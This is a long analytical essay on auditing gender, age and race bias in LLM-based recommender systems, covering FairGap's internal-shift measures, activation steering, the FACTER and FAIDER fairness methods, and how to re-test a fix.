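The direction in which a list moves, combined with its change in hits, is more informative than similarity. If a woman's list moves towards what women usually watch and loses films she would have liked, the model has probably stereotyped her. If it moves the same way but gains hits, the stereotype happened to fit her. If it changes in no particular direction and keeps the same number of hits, the change more likely reflects sensitivity to wording or run-to-run variation.

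### Past behaviour as evidence of taste

All these measures of benefit assume that held-out data shows what people like. Ma and colleagues note that preference-based tests reflect users' welfare better than list similarity does but depend on accurate estimates of preference and benefit. They also list unequal exposure among the biases in interaction histories. People can only rate items they have come across, and those may be the items an earlier recommender showed them.

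Suppose a woman enjoys romances and thrillers equally, but her old streaming service showed her three romances for every thriller. Her held-out history might contain 15 romances and 5 thrillers. If the catalogue has equal numbers of both, a list of ten random romances will on average get three times as many hits as a list of ten random thrillers. A model that stereotypes her as a romance fan would therefore appear to personalise better than one that treats her two interests equally.

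This could affect MovieLens directly, since its ratings come from a website that recommends films to its users. The consequences are more serious for jobs. If earlier systems seldom showed women senior posts, few women will have applied for them, and a test based on past applications will give a higher score to a model that keeps recommending junior posts to women.

Held-out data has other limits too. If a recommender suggests a film the user hasn't rated, the test counts it as a miss, even though the user may love the film but not have heard of it. This penalises a recommender for introducing people to new things, which is much of its purpose. For CFaiRLLM, Deldjoo and Di Noia converted LastFM play counts into ratings from 1 to 5, but a song that someone often plays in the background isn't necessarily a favourite.

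The most direct remedy is to ask people. An auditor could show real users their neutral and sensitive lists, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which they prefer and which items they already know. The auditor could also ask whether they want the model to consider their gender, age or race for that request. Some women may prefer the list that took their gender into account and still object to a system that used it without asking. Kantharuban and colleagues argue on similar grounds that users should be able to see when a model has inferred their identity and control how it uses that information.

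## What the lists do not show about the cause

If an auditor finds that stating a user's gender makes the user's recommendations worse, the auditor still has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Ma and colleagues describe sources of bias ranging from the training data to the design of the surrounding system. Any of these could be the cause, and comparing recommendation lists measures only their combined effect.

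### One pair of lists, two faults

Suppose a job service searches its advertisements for suitable posts and passes them to a language model, which ranks them and shows the user the top three. A man gets Finance Manager, Senior Accountant and Auditor. A woman with the same history gets Auditor, Bookkeeper and Payroll Clerk. At least two faults could produce these lists:

- The search finds all five jobs for the man but leaves out the two senior ones for the woman. The language model ranks whatever it receives in the same way for both.
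- The search finds all five jobs for both users, but the language model moves the senior ones to the bottom for the woman.

Hiding the user's gender from the language model would fix bias in the model's ranking but not in the search that supplies the jobs. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes a similar point about document search: no later stage can recover what the search leaves out. Someone with access to both stages can separate the two faults by giving the language model the woman's profile with the five jobs the search returned for the man. If the senior jobs now come first, the search caused the difference.

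Testing each part alone isn't enough either. The same paper cites a 2019 result by Dwork and Ilvento that a system can be unfair even when each of its components is fair to groups. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) found that adding a search stage often made language models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters less fair, so a small model that passes an audit by itself may fail inside a product.

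### Measuring shifts inside the model

Even when the language model causes the unfairness, the lists don't show how the user's attribute affected them. FairGap, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, therefore also measures what changes inside the model when one sentence about the user changes.

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state. FairGap takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which can reflect everything before it, at four depths: a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers, and at the end. If $h_\ell^{(a)}$ and $h_\ell^{(b)}$ are the states for the two prompts at depth $\ell$, the internal shift for a user is

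$$d_{\text{in}} = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \left(1 - \cos\left(h_\ell^{(a)}, h_\ell^{(b)}\right)\right).$$

The weights $w_\ell$ come from a linear classifier that predicts from the hidden state which version of the prompt the model received. The more the classifier outperforms guessing at a given depth, the more weight that depth gets. The weights seem to matter little. When the user's race changed in film prompts for Mistral-7B, the shifts at the four depths were about 0.0001, 0.008, 0.062 and 0.211, and their weighted and unweighted averages were both 0.070. The classifier can presumably detect the race at every depth, since the prompt states it.

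Lu and colleagues then rank the users by internal shift and by output shift, the difference between their two lists, and compute the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the users whose hidden states changed most also had the lists that changed most. The averages over six models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets, were:

| Attribute changed | Films | Books | Games |
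|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.115 (−0.154 to 0.315) | 0.065 (−0.011 to 0.192) | 0.120 (0.001 to 0.267) |
| Age | 0.123 (−0.002 to 0.238) | 0.073 (−0.054 to 0.200) | 0.131 (−0.047 to 0.379) |
| Race | 0.224 (0.056 to 0.370) | 0.055 (−0.062 to 0.153) | 0.040 (−0.018 to 0.132) |

According to the paper's abstract, the correlation rarely exceeds 0.22. That is roughly the highest of the nine averages, but 10 of the 54 individual correlations are above it, seven of them for films. Even these are weak, since the highest, 0.379, leaves about 86% of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other.

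### Why the correlation is low

Lu and colleagues conclude that internal and output shifts are different things, and that an audit should report both. The low correlations may also come from the way they measured the internal shift. With Llama-8B and films, they tried reading the hidden states at other places in the prompt:

| Hidden state used | Correlation, gender | Correlation, race |
|---|---|---|
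| Words stating the attribute | −0.244 | −0.104 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.064 | 0.289 |
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.181 | 0.166 |

A correlation that changes sign with the place of measurement is hard to treat as a property of the model.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) found much higher correlations with a more targeted measurement. They used 50 sets of matched conversations, each ending in a request for five films. In one version the user hints at an identity, for example through a cultural reference, and in the other the hints are neutral. To choose the layers, they used activation patching, which meant running the model on the neutral conversation but replacing the hidden state at one layer with the state from the hinted conversation. If this moved the model's next-token prediction most of the way to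 its prediction for the hinted conversation, that layer was carrying the effect.

At the ten layers with the largest effect, the internal shift correlated with how much the plots of the recommended films changed. For hints that the user was Black, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.82 in all five models. The highest correlation for any identity was 0.87. Hints that the user was white had no significant effect on the films, and the correlation for them was never above 0.34.

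The two experiments differ in more than the choice of layers. In FairGap, every user gets the same sentence, whereas some hinted conversations probably contain much stronger hints than others, which would make both shifts increase together. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of identity from the effect of topic. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get different films because of the subject of the conversation. Still, their results make it doubtful that hidden states and lists are as weakly related as FairGap suggests.

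### Stable lists, changed states

FairGap sorts users into four classes by whether each shift is high or low:

| | Low internal shift | High internal shift |
|---|---|---|
| **High output shift** | List changes, state barely does | Both change |
| **Low output shift** | Both stable | List stable, state changes |

The users in the bottom-right class matter most for the argument, because an audit that compared only the lists would find no unfairness to them. With Llama-8B, one of these users, a MovieLens user whose stated age was changed, had an output shift of only 0.114 but an internal shift of 0.024. Another user's two lists had no films in common, but the internal shift was smaller, at 0.003.

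The bottom-right class contained 20% of users for Llama-8B when gender changed in film prompts, and 33% for Qwen-7B when race changed in book prompts. These shares depend on the cut-off for a "high" internal shift. Lu and colleagues choose the two cut-offs that put the centres of the four classes furthest apart, and reject any that leave a class empty. Some users will therefore always be in the bottom-right class, even if all the internal shifts are small. A "low" output shift is relative too, since the average output shift in that Qwen-7B condition was 0.684.

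In a repeat of the Llama-8B analysis with simpler cut-offs, splitting both measures at the median put 23.4% of users in the class, and splitting both at the 75th percentile put 18.4% there. Two unrelated measures would give 25% and 18.75%. The size of the class therefore adds little to what the low correlation already showed, and it isn't evidence of a distinct group of users with a hidden problem.

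### The steering experiment

If the internal shift causes the output shift, reducing the first should reduce the second. Lu and colleagues tested this by activation steering, which means altering hidden states while the model runs. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for "man" prompts from the average for "woman" prompts and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a gender direction $v$, which they removed from each hidden state $h$:

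$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

They did this at the five layers where the two averages differed most, while the model was reading the prompt but not while it was writing the list. They measured the results in three conditions:

| Model and items | Internal shift | Output shift | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, films | 0.00108 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 | 0.153 → −0.002 |
| Qwen-7B, films | 0.00683 → 0.00092 | 0.400 → 0.499 | 0.315 → 0.108 |
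| Qwen-7B, books | 0.00324 → 0.00194 | 0.381 → 0.588 | 0.192 → 0.087 |

After the researchers removed the direction that distinguished men from women in Qwen-32B, the internal shift fell almost eightfold, but the output shift more than doubled. The lists for men and women had become much less alike.

The middle row is less reliable. The internal shift is a weighted average of the shifts at four depths, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which the paper gives elsewhere as 0.00198 for this condition. The starting value in the row is higher than that. The four shifts average 0.00087, about the same as the figure after steering, so the apparent sevenfold fall may come from a wrong starting value. For books, the fall was only 1.7-fold.

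Lu and colleagues infer that the gender direction isn't the only cause of the difference between lists, and that removing it destabilises the model. That instability alone could explain the result. If steering made Qwen-32B a worse recommender, its lists might become more erratic for all users, and any small difference between two prompts would then change them more.

Other experiments make this plausible. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) found that removing the parts of a model involved in biased output also affected unrelated tasks, such as recognising names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied hiring decisions and found that removing race and gender directions left some models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks instead moved each state to the midpoint between the groups. If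 "woman" prompts typically measure 11 along the gender direction and "man" prompts 9, the midpoint is 10, a value that often occurs in the model. Removing the direction sets the value to 0, which may never have occurred before.

Measuring how well the lists match users' genres after steering would help settle the matter, as would removing a random direction of the same kind to see whether the lists diverge as much. Lu and colleagues report neither check, but Yan and colleagues ran the second. When the conversation hinted at race and age, suppressing the race direction at a few layers of Qwen3-8B, chosen by patching, lowered the share of films associated with a race by 0.128. Suppressing a random direction changed it by 0.001. Their intervention worked for only some models and attributes, but it shows that steering doesn't have to backfire.

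### Is a hidden shift unfair?

Two prompts with different words will produce different hidden states somewhere in a model, even if its lists never depend on gender, because the model has to represent a word whether or not the word affects the list. Lu and colleagues assume that the change is a bias when they call users with stable lists and changed hidden states victims of "silent internal bias". Swapping "left-handed" for "right-handed" would also change the hidden states, and FairGap doesn't measure by how much.

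A model also doesn't necessarily use everything a classifier can read from its hidden states. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from hidden states and measured the effect on the model's performance. They found no correlation between how easily a classifier could read a property and how much the task depended on it.

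*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a classifier that reads truth and falsehood from a model's hidden states. Removing features that mattered to both the classifier and the model's output flipped 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the classifier flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

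In *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, Cui, Wang and Ning (2026) instead measure bias by how well a classifier can predict a sensitive attribute from the hidden state, regardless of the recommendations. They reason that a list can't depend on gender if the state that produces it contains no information about gender. That is true, but lists can also be equal when the state does contain that information.

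Less information can even make a model less fair. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested how often a model linked "black", rather than "white", with negative words. An unbiased model would do so half the time. Safety training raised the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%, which the paper attributes to the trained model reading the words as colours and not as races. When the prompts included racial names, the rate fell to 38.5%.

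The best defence of FairGap is that a hidden difference may surface when the prompt changes. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, four open models given a simple prompt and an instruction to avoid bias invited Black and white candidates to interview at nearly equal rates. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Editing the race and gender directions nearly closed the gap, so the models had been using information about race and gender, which a test with only the simple prompt would not have revealed.

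This shows that equal output under one prompt doesn't guarantee equal output under another, but not that the size of an internal shift predicts which models or users will be affected. To test that, a researcher could take users whose lists barely change under the standard prompt and divide them into those with large and small internal shifts. The researcher would then vary the prompt, for instance by asking for jobs instead of films, adding a company's instructions or sampling the answers. If the lists then diverge more for users with large shifts, the internal shift is a useful warning. If they diverge equally in both groups, it is probably harmless. The researcher would also need to run the same comparison with an irrelevant attribute, because some histories may make a model sensitive to any added sentence.

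Until someone does this, it seems fairer to treat an internal shift as a reason to run more tests than as unfairness in itself, because a woman who would get the same list as a man under every prompt she might realistically send is no worse off.

### Closed models

Outsiders can't make these internal measurements on the models behind the most popular chatbots. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that editing hidden states requires the model's weights, which the makers of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini don't release. The companies could run such tests themselves, but outside auditors can see only the text the models produce.

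Asking the model for its reasons is an unreliable way to find the cause. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning.

Outsiders can vary the input. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* compares the effect of an identity sentence with that of three rewordings of the request. Across GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open model Qwen3-8B, the identity sentence changed the lists more on average than the rewordings did, so general sensitivity to wording cannot be the whole explanation.

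Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, went further by adding information in stages. They asked three closed models to pick 10 posts out of 100 from the social network X. The prompts included only the text at first, then also likes and follower counts, and finally the post authors' demographics. This tests fairness to post authors, but the same method would work for users.

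Authors aged 65 and over were already over-represented by 3.5 percentage points when the models received only the text. When the request was for controversial posts, 72% of the total demographic skew came from the text and 15% from the likes and follower counts. For engaging posts, the figures were 29% and 58%. Stating the authors' demographics added little in most cases, but they were added last, so any influence they shared with the text, likes or follower counts would already have been attributed to those. A second run that added demographics first would show how much the split depends on the order.

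## From a measured gap to a remedy

In the FaiRLLM paper, Zhang and colleagues measured gaps in ChatGPT's recommendations but left ways of reducing them to future work. CFaiRLLM also only diagnoses unfairness, which Cui and colleagues say was intentional. Other researchers have since tried fairness instructions, self-revising prompts, new ways of choosing items, and training. Most of these remedies improved some score, but it is much less clear that they made recommendations fairer.

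### What a developer still needs to know

FaiRLLM measured a gap for race in film recommendations, with an SNSR of 0.166 on Jaccard similarity. A developer can't tell from this number which part of the system causes the gap, and the choice of remedy depends on the cause. Ma and colleagues note that changes to prompts and outputs are easy to deploy and work on closed models. Changes to the training data or the model can address deeper causes but require far more access.

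The developer also needs a target. Ideally, according to Zhang and colleagues, every group's list would be equally similar to the neutral list, which would make SNSR zero. That may not be desirable for an attribute like age, because children and adults should get different films.

A measure of harm is the hardest thing to supply. If one group's list is far from the neutral list because it contains films that group would enjoy more, making it more like the neutral list would make it worse for them. The developer could also close the gap by changing the other groups' lists, and SNSR would improve just as much.

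### Easy ways to get a perfect score

A developer who cared only about list similarity could reach an SNSR of about zero in several useless ways. The direct distance below is the Jaccard distance between two groups' lists, assuming greedy decoding for the first two rows:

| Change to the recommender | SNSR | Direct distance | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same ten popular films | 0 | 0 | No personalisation |
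| Delete the sensitive attribute from every request | 0 | 0 | The default list |
| Give ten random films to anyone who states an attribute | About 0 | About 1 | Worse lists for disclosing |
| Alter the closest groups' lists until they are as far from neutral as the furthest | 0 | Anything | Worse lists for some, better for nobody |

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the prompt may be a good remedy for job recommendations, but it passes FaiRLLM automatically, because a sensitive prompt without its attribute is the neutral prompt. Everyone then gets the default list, and FaiRLLM was motivated by the concern that this list might suit some groups better than others. Deletion would also remove information that some users want the model to use, such as a student's gender in a request for scholarships.

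Deletion also leaves implicit cues in place. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer gender and occupation from a user's text after explicit attributes are removed. A filter might delete "female" from "I'm a female nurse looking for work near my husband's office" and still leave enough for the model to guess the user's gender. A re-test with only stated attributes would give a perfect result, so a developer who adds such a filter has to test it with names, pronouns and ordinary conversation.

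Requiring the recommender to stay accurate rules out the random films, and usually the identical ones. Some bad solutions still meet this requirement, because average accuracy can hold steady while accuracy rises for one group and falls for another.

### Telling the model to be fair

Rotar and colleagues tested the cheapest remedy, which is to add a sentence about fairness to the prompt. Ordinary users can do this themselves with any chatbot. They tried three versions:

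- **Unbiased role:** the prompt describes the model as an unbiased recommender that doesn't discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes.
- **General instruction:** the prompt tells the model to reflect on biases that might come from "inferred or stated user characteristics" and to keep its recommendations fair.
- **Attribute named:** the prompt contains the same instruction to reflect, but specifies gender or age as the bias to avoid.

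They sampled 300 users each for news and jobs and sent the requests to three open models. Their best result was for age in job recommendations. With the general instruction, Llama 3.1's SNSV on Jaccard similarity fell from 0.208 to 0.054, a reduction of 74%. The SNSR values show how much the effect depended on the model and the attribute:

| Lists and attribute | Model | No instruction | Unbiased role | General instruction | Attribute named |
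|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, age | Gemma 2 | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| | Mistral | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Jobs, gender | Gemma 2 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| | Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
| News, gender | Gemma 2 | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
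| | Mistral | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.083 |

For jobs, the instructions reduced the age gap in eight of nine cases but widened the gender gap in seven of nine. All three versions at least doubled Gemma's gender gap. Gemma's gap also rose from 0.048 to at least 0.125 on BERTScore, which compares titles by meaning, so different wordings of the same job can't explain the increase.

One possible explanation is that an instruction to avoid bias makes the model give more weight to the attribute it should ignore, so a pronoun that had little effect on its own may then have more. Rotar and colleagues didn't test this. Trying an unrelated instruction of similar length, such as one about spelling, would show whether the mention of fairness matters or any extra text has the same effect.

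A smaller gap also didn't always mean that lists moved closer to the neutral list. In the models whose similarities Rotar and colleagues plotted, lists for "her", "him" and "them" were generally most like the neutral lists when the prompt had no instruction or only the unbiased role. Yet Llama's gender gap for jobs was smallest when the prompt named gender, perhaps partly because the lists for all three pronouns moved away from the neutral list. For age, naming the attribute gave the highest similarity to the neutral lists, so that improvement looks more genuine.

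#### The cost in accuracy

Rotar and colleagues report that their prompts improved fairness by up to 74% while keeping effectiveness comparable. They measured effectiveness by how similar in meaning the recommendations were to the jobs people later applied for or the categories of news they read. But with Llama, some of the prompts lowered this score considerably, and the paper is inconsistent about which ones.

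This table's column headings are probably wrong. According to the text, the unbiased role caused the drop in scores for jobs, but the table shows the low scores under the general instruction. For news, the text attributes the drop to the unbiased role and the general instruction, but the table shows low scores under the general instruction and the named attribute. Both contradictions disappear if the columns follow the same order as in the paper's fairness table.

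The general instruction made Llama less accurate whether or not the headings are right. In the jobs test, the average score across the four social roles fell from 0.41 to 0.37 (a loss of 11%) if the headings are wrong, or to 0.29 (a loss of 29%) if they are right. The 74% improvement came from this same condition. For news, the score with the neutral prompt fell by about a quarter either way, from 0.61 to 0.46.

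Gemma's result for age is less dramatic but more convincing. Naming the attribute reduced its age gap for jobs by 37%, from 0.571 to 0.360, and lowered the average accuracy score by only about 1%. But naming gender tripled the gender gap, and a developer who tested only the first case would miss this and call the remedy a success.

#### News for "her"

Rotar and colleagues also counted gendered words in the recommended headlines. When the prompt named gender as the bias to avoid and referred to the user as "her", the headlines contained a disproportionate number of female words. The researchers also read the lists and found more stories about women's achievements and women's sport. The lists for users referred to as "him" or "them" hardly changed.

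This may come from a reasonable idea of fairness towards women as a group, whose achievements get less coverage. But it doesn't serve a woman who has been reading about baseball and interest rates well, because she gets news about women instead of news about her interests. The general instruction produced the most balanced wording across pronouns and models, so it seems safer not to name the attribute in a news prompt. For jobs, naming gender worked better with Llama and Mistral, so no single instruction suits both tasks.

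### FACTER's rising threshold

FACTER, which Fayyazi and colleagues published in 2025, replaces a fixed instruction with prompts that change in response to detected violations. It gives each set of recommendations a score,

$$S = \left(1 - \cos(\hat{y}, y)\right) + 0.7\,\Delta,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the embedding of the recommendations and $y$ is the embedding of what the user actually chose. The first part therefore measures prediction error. The fairness penalty, $\Delta$, is the largest distance between this user's recommendations and those for users with similar histories but different sensitive attributes. The method then works as follows:

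1. Compute the scores for a calibration set of users, and set a threshold $Q$ that 90% of them fall below.
2. For each new user, count a violation if $S$ exceeds $Q$.
3. Keep the last 50 violations. If the same combination of group and item feature appears at least three times, add a rule to the prompt. Repeated violations involving women and romance films, for example, add a rule to avoid romance for female users.
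4. After each violation, move the threshold towards the score that exceeded it: $Q_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,Q + 0.05\,S$.

The last step makes it hard to interpret the number of violations. A violation always has a score above the threshold, so the threshold can only rise. If it starts at 1.0 and 20 violations each score 1.6, it ends at about 1.39. A score of 1.3 would then count as a violation at the start but not at the end, even though the recommendations are no better.

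#### What the reproduction found

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues re-tested FACTER and counted violations against both the moving threshold and the original one. They ran the method over the test users three times, keeping the accumulated rules, and averaged the final counts over three random seeds. For open requests, the results were:

| Dataset and model | No fairness instruction, fixed threshold | FACTER, fixed threshold | FACTER, moving threshold |
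|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, Llama 3 | 42.7 | 35.3 | 9.0 |
| MovieLens, Llama 2 | 45.3 | 60.0 | 8.3 |
| MovieLens, Mistral | 39.3 | 37.0 | 7.3 |
| Amazon, Llama 3 | 107.7 | 110.7 | 3.0 |

FACTER seems to eliminate most violations when the threshold moves, but with a fixed threshold the count rose in two of the four rows and barely changed in a third. In the fourth row it fell from 42.7 to 35.3, which could be due to chance because the counts varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 6.

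CFR is the average distance between a user's recommendations before and after a change in sensitive attributes. It got worse in all four rows. For Llama 3 on Amazon, it rose from 0.879 to 0.922. On MovieLens, it rose to 0.702, whereas Fayyazi and colleagues had reported a fall from 0.742 to 0.591.

The form of the rules may explain the increase. A rule to avoid romance for female users applies only to women, so the repaired prompt explicitly treats men and women differently, and changing the user's gender now also changes which rule applies. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues likewise suspect that the rules push the model towards different parts of the catalogue when the user's attributes change. The romance rule could also harm a woman whose history is full of romances.

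They also looked at the scores of the violations. Over the three passes, the average prediction error fell from 0.881 to 0.804, while the fairness penalty rose from 0.872 to 1.283. They infer that the model prioritized accurate prediction over the added rules. Part of the rise in the penalty could come from how the violations were selected. If they counted violations against the moving threshold, the last pass would include only the most extreme cases, and the average penalty would rise even if the model's behavior had not changed.

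A fixed fairness instruction did about as well as the whole FACTER procedure when the model ranked 40 candidates, but neither helped much. Llama 3 on MovieLens had 61.3 violations with no instruction, 55.7 with the fixed one and 60.3 with FACTER, all counted against the original threshold. CFR was 0.533, 0.534 and 0.553, in the same order. FACTER also had the lowest ranking accuracy, with an NDCG of 0.438 against 0.466 with no instruction.

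The reproduction doesn't establish what happened in the original experiment. The threshold appears to fall in the original paper's text, stay constant in one of its equations, and move in its code. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues chose the moving version partly because its results were closest to the published ones. They also had to guess which films counted as correct, and their accuracy for open requests was far below that of the original.

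Another problem with FACTER is that its score compares the recommendations with what the user chose, which a live service can't know when it makes them. Dropping this comparison would leave only the fairness penalty, which would allow the useless solutions again.

### Choosing items against a fixed threshold

Wu and He designed FAIDER, published in November 2026, to avoid the moving threshold. It acts while the list is being built, one film at a time, and keeps the definition of a violation constant. It measures the distance between each partial list and reference recommendations for users of another gender with similar histories. The disparity $\Delta$ is the largest of these distances.

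The hard version rejects any film that would push $\Delta$ above the threshold, and returns no list if it runs out of acceptable films. The soft version chooses the film $c$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(c) - \lambda\,\Delta(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability the model gives to the film, $\Delta(c)$ is the disparity after adding it, and λ sets the weight on fairness. After each complete list, a violation raises λ by 0.0475 and a list without one lowers it by 0.0025. The increase is 19 times the decrease, so λ stays level on average when one list in 20 is a violation.

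Wu and He prove a limit on the violation rate after $T$ lists:

$$\text{violation rate} \le 0.05 + \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{0.05\,T}.$$

If λ rises by 2 over 1,000 lists, the rate is at most 9%. This limit approaches 5% only if λ stops growing, which requires that a large enough λ always produces an acceptable list. The rule can't ensure that, since the available films may include no acceptable choice.

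On MovieLens and Amazon, both versions had a lower CFR than FACTER, UP5 and an untreated model. With Llama 3.1 on MovieLens, the soft version had a CFR of 0.243, compared with 0.701 for the untreated model and 0.440 for FACTER. Its NDCG was 0.397, slightly below the untreated model's 0.402.

The comparison for the other model, Qwen3-8B, is unreliable. All 18 baseline figures, for the untreated model, UP5 and FACTER on both datasets, are identical to those in the 2025 FACTER study, which didn't test a Qwen model. Wu and He probably copied them. FAIDER also chose from films supplied to it, which can lower CFR by itself. In the FACTER reproduction, switching Llama 3 from open requests to a fixed candidate set reduced CFR by 0.134 without any fairness intervention. That is more than Soft FAIDER's advantage of 0.117 over FACTER with Qwen on MovieLens.

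Better evidence comes from varying FAIDER's own settings. As Wu and He raised a constant λ from 0 to 4, CFR fell steadily and so did accuracy. This suggests that the penalty makes lists less sensitive to the stated gender but also less accurate.

Two difficulties from the start of this section remain. FAIDER takes its threshold from the disparities in calibration lists, so a recommender with large gaps gets a lenient threshold. The term $\log p(c)$ rewards films to which the model assigns a high probability, which the user may not like. These could include films that the model recommends to women because of a stereotype.

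Every list the hard version returns meets the threshold, but the soft version had a lower CFR in three of four tests. The threshold, an imperfect proxy, compares different people with similar histories, while CFR compares the same person under two descriptions. Wu and He tested only gender.

### Training the unfairness away

Developers with access to a model can also use training to make it ignore sensitive attributes. *UP5* (2023) keeps the language model fixed and trains a separate prompt for each attribute. Each prompt is made of vectors rather than readable words and is placed before the user's request. The training rewards good recommendations and penalises vectors that let a classifier recover the attribute. A separate module can combine the prompts to protect several attributes at once.

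*UP5* reports less unfairness with high accuracy, but Miró López-Feliu and colleagues couldn't rerun its method because the trained files were missing and the code no longer worked with current software. Cui and colleagues say this kind of training is also unstable. Their alternative removes from the model's hidden states the directions that reveal a sensitive attribute, then trains small added modules to recover lost accuracy.

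How good their results look depends on the baseline. After they removed gender, their model ranked the right film first out of 100 candidates for 39.7% of MovieLens users. That is 13 percentage points better than the published result for UP5, which uses a different underlying model, but 18 points worse than their own model's 58.0% before the treatment. When they used the full set of added modules to treat gender, age and occupation together, accuracy recovered to 56.1%.

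Cui and colleagues judge fairness from the hidden state alone, so a good score still needs a check on the output. Paired prompts are a natural way to do this. The check matters because, in Lu and colleagues' steering experiment, removing a gender direction made men's and women's recommendation lists less alike.

### The case for publishing a diagnosis alone

Auditors need not have a remedy before they publish. Zhang and colleagues needed nothing from OpenAI except answers to their prompts. A company has the model's weights, the training data and the records of what users chose, so it can much more easily find the cause and fix it. Requiring a remedy before publication would therefore leave companies to audit themselves.

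Publishing a measured gap can also lead companies to fix it. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) re-tested commercial programs that classify people's gender from images of their faces. A 2018 audit had named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ and shown that their programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions, which had error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower than before. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women.

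Five companies are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that being named made a difference. The example also shows that list comparisons lack a clear definition of error. A misclassified face is plainly an error, and everyone can agree that fewer errors are better, but a company told that one group's lists are closer to a neutral list than another's can reasonably ask what it should change them to. A finding such as "women with the same history see jobs that pay 8% less" is more likely to lead to a repair.

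So far there is little sign that audits of LLM recommenders have prompted a comparable response. The changes between the ChatGPT that FaiRLLM tested and GPT-4o were mixed and don't look like an attempt to fix the published gaps. FaiRLLM's most visible influence has been on research, where Rotar and colleagues used its measures to test their fairness instructions.

### Re-testing after a fix

A re-test has to show that users are better off, and that the score didn't improve for some other reason. The failures above suggest what it should include:

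1. **The same yardstick before and after.** The auditor fixes the similarity measure, the thresholds and the rules for matching titles before seeing any results. If the fix changes the task, for instance from open requests to a candidate list, the auditor runs the old model on the new task too.
2. **A control for the extra text.** When the fix is an instruction, the auditor also tests an unrelated instruction of similar length.
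3. **Attributes the fix didn't target.** An instruction about age needs a test for gender, and the auditor should include combinations of the two.
4. **New prompts and implicit cues.** A developer may have tuned the fix to the published prompts. The re-test therefore needs different wordings, names and histories, and some longer conversations, since Ma and colleagues note that most remedies have only faced single requests.
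5. **Benefit for each group.** The auditor reports how many hits each group gained or lost, or the change in salary and seniority for jobs. Where possible, users should also compare the old and new lists without knowing which is which.
6. **Requests where the attribute should matter.** A fixed recommender should still find women's scholarships for a woman who asks for them.

The re-test also needs repeated runs of both versions, because a fix can change how much the lists vary by chance. Suppose that before the fix, a man's and a woman's lists share 6.1 films out of ten, while two lists from the same prompt share 8.1. After the fix, the numbers are 7.5 and 9.0. The shortfall compared with repeated lists has fallen from 2.0 films to 1.5, so only 0.5 of the 1.4 additional films that the man's and woman's lists share comes from a weaker effect of gender. The other 0.9 comes from steadier output.

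The auditor can calculate this change in the shortfall for each user and bootstrap the average, as in the earlier protocol for repeated prompts. Using the same users before and after keeps differences in their tastes from adding noise. If the interval for the change includes zero, the developer can't yet claim to have reduced the effect of gender, however much the raw similarity has risen.
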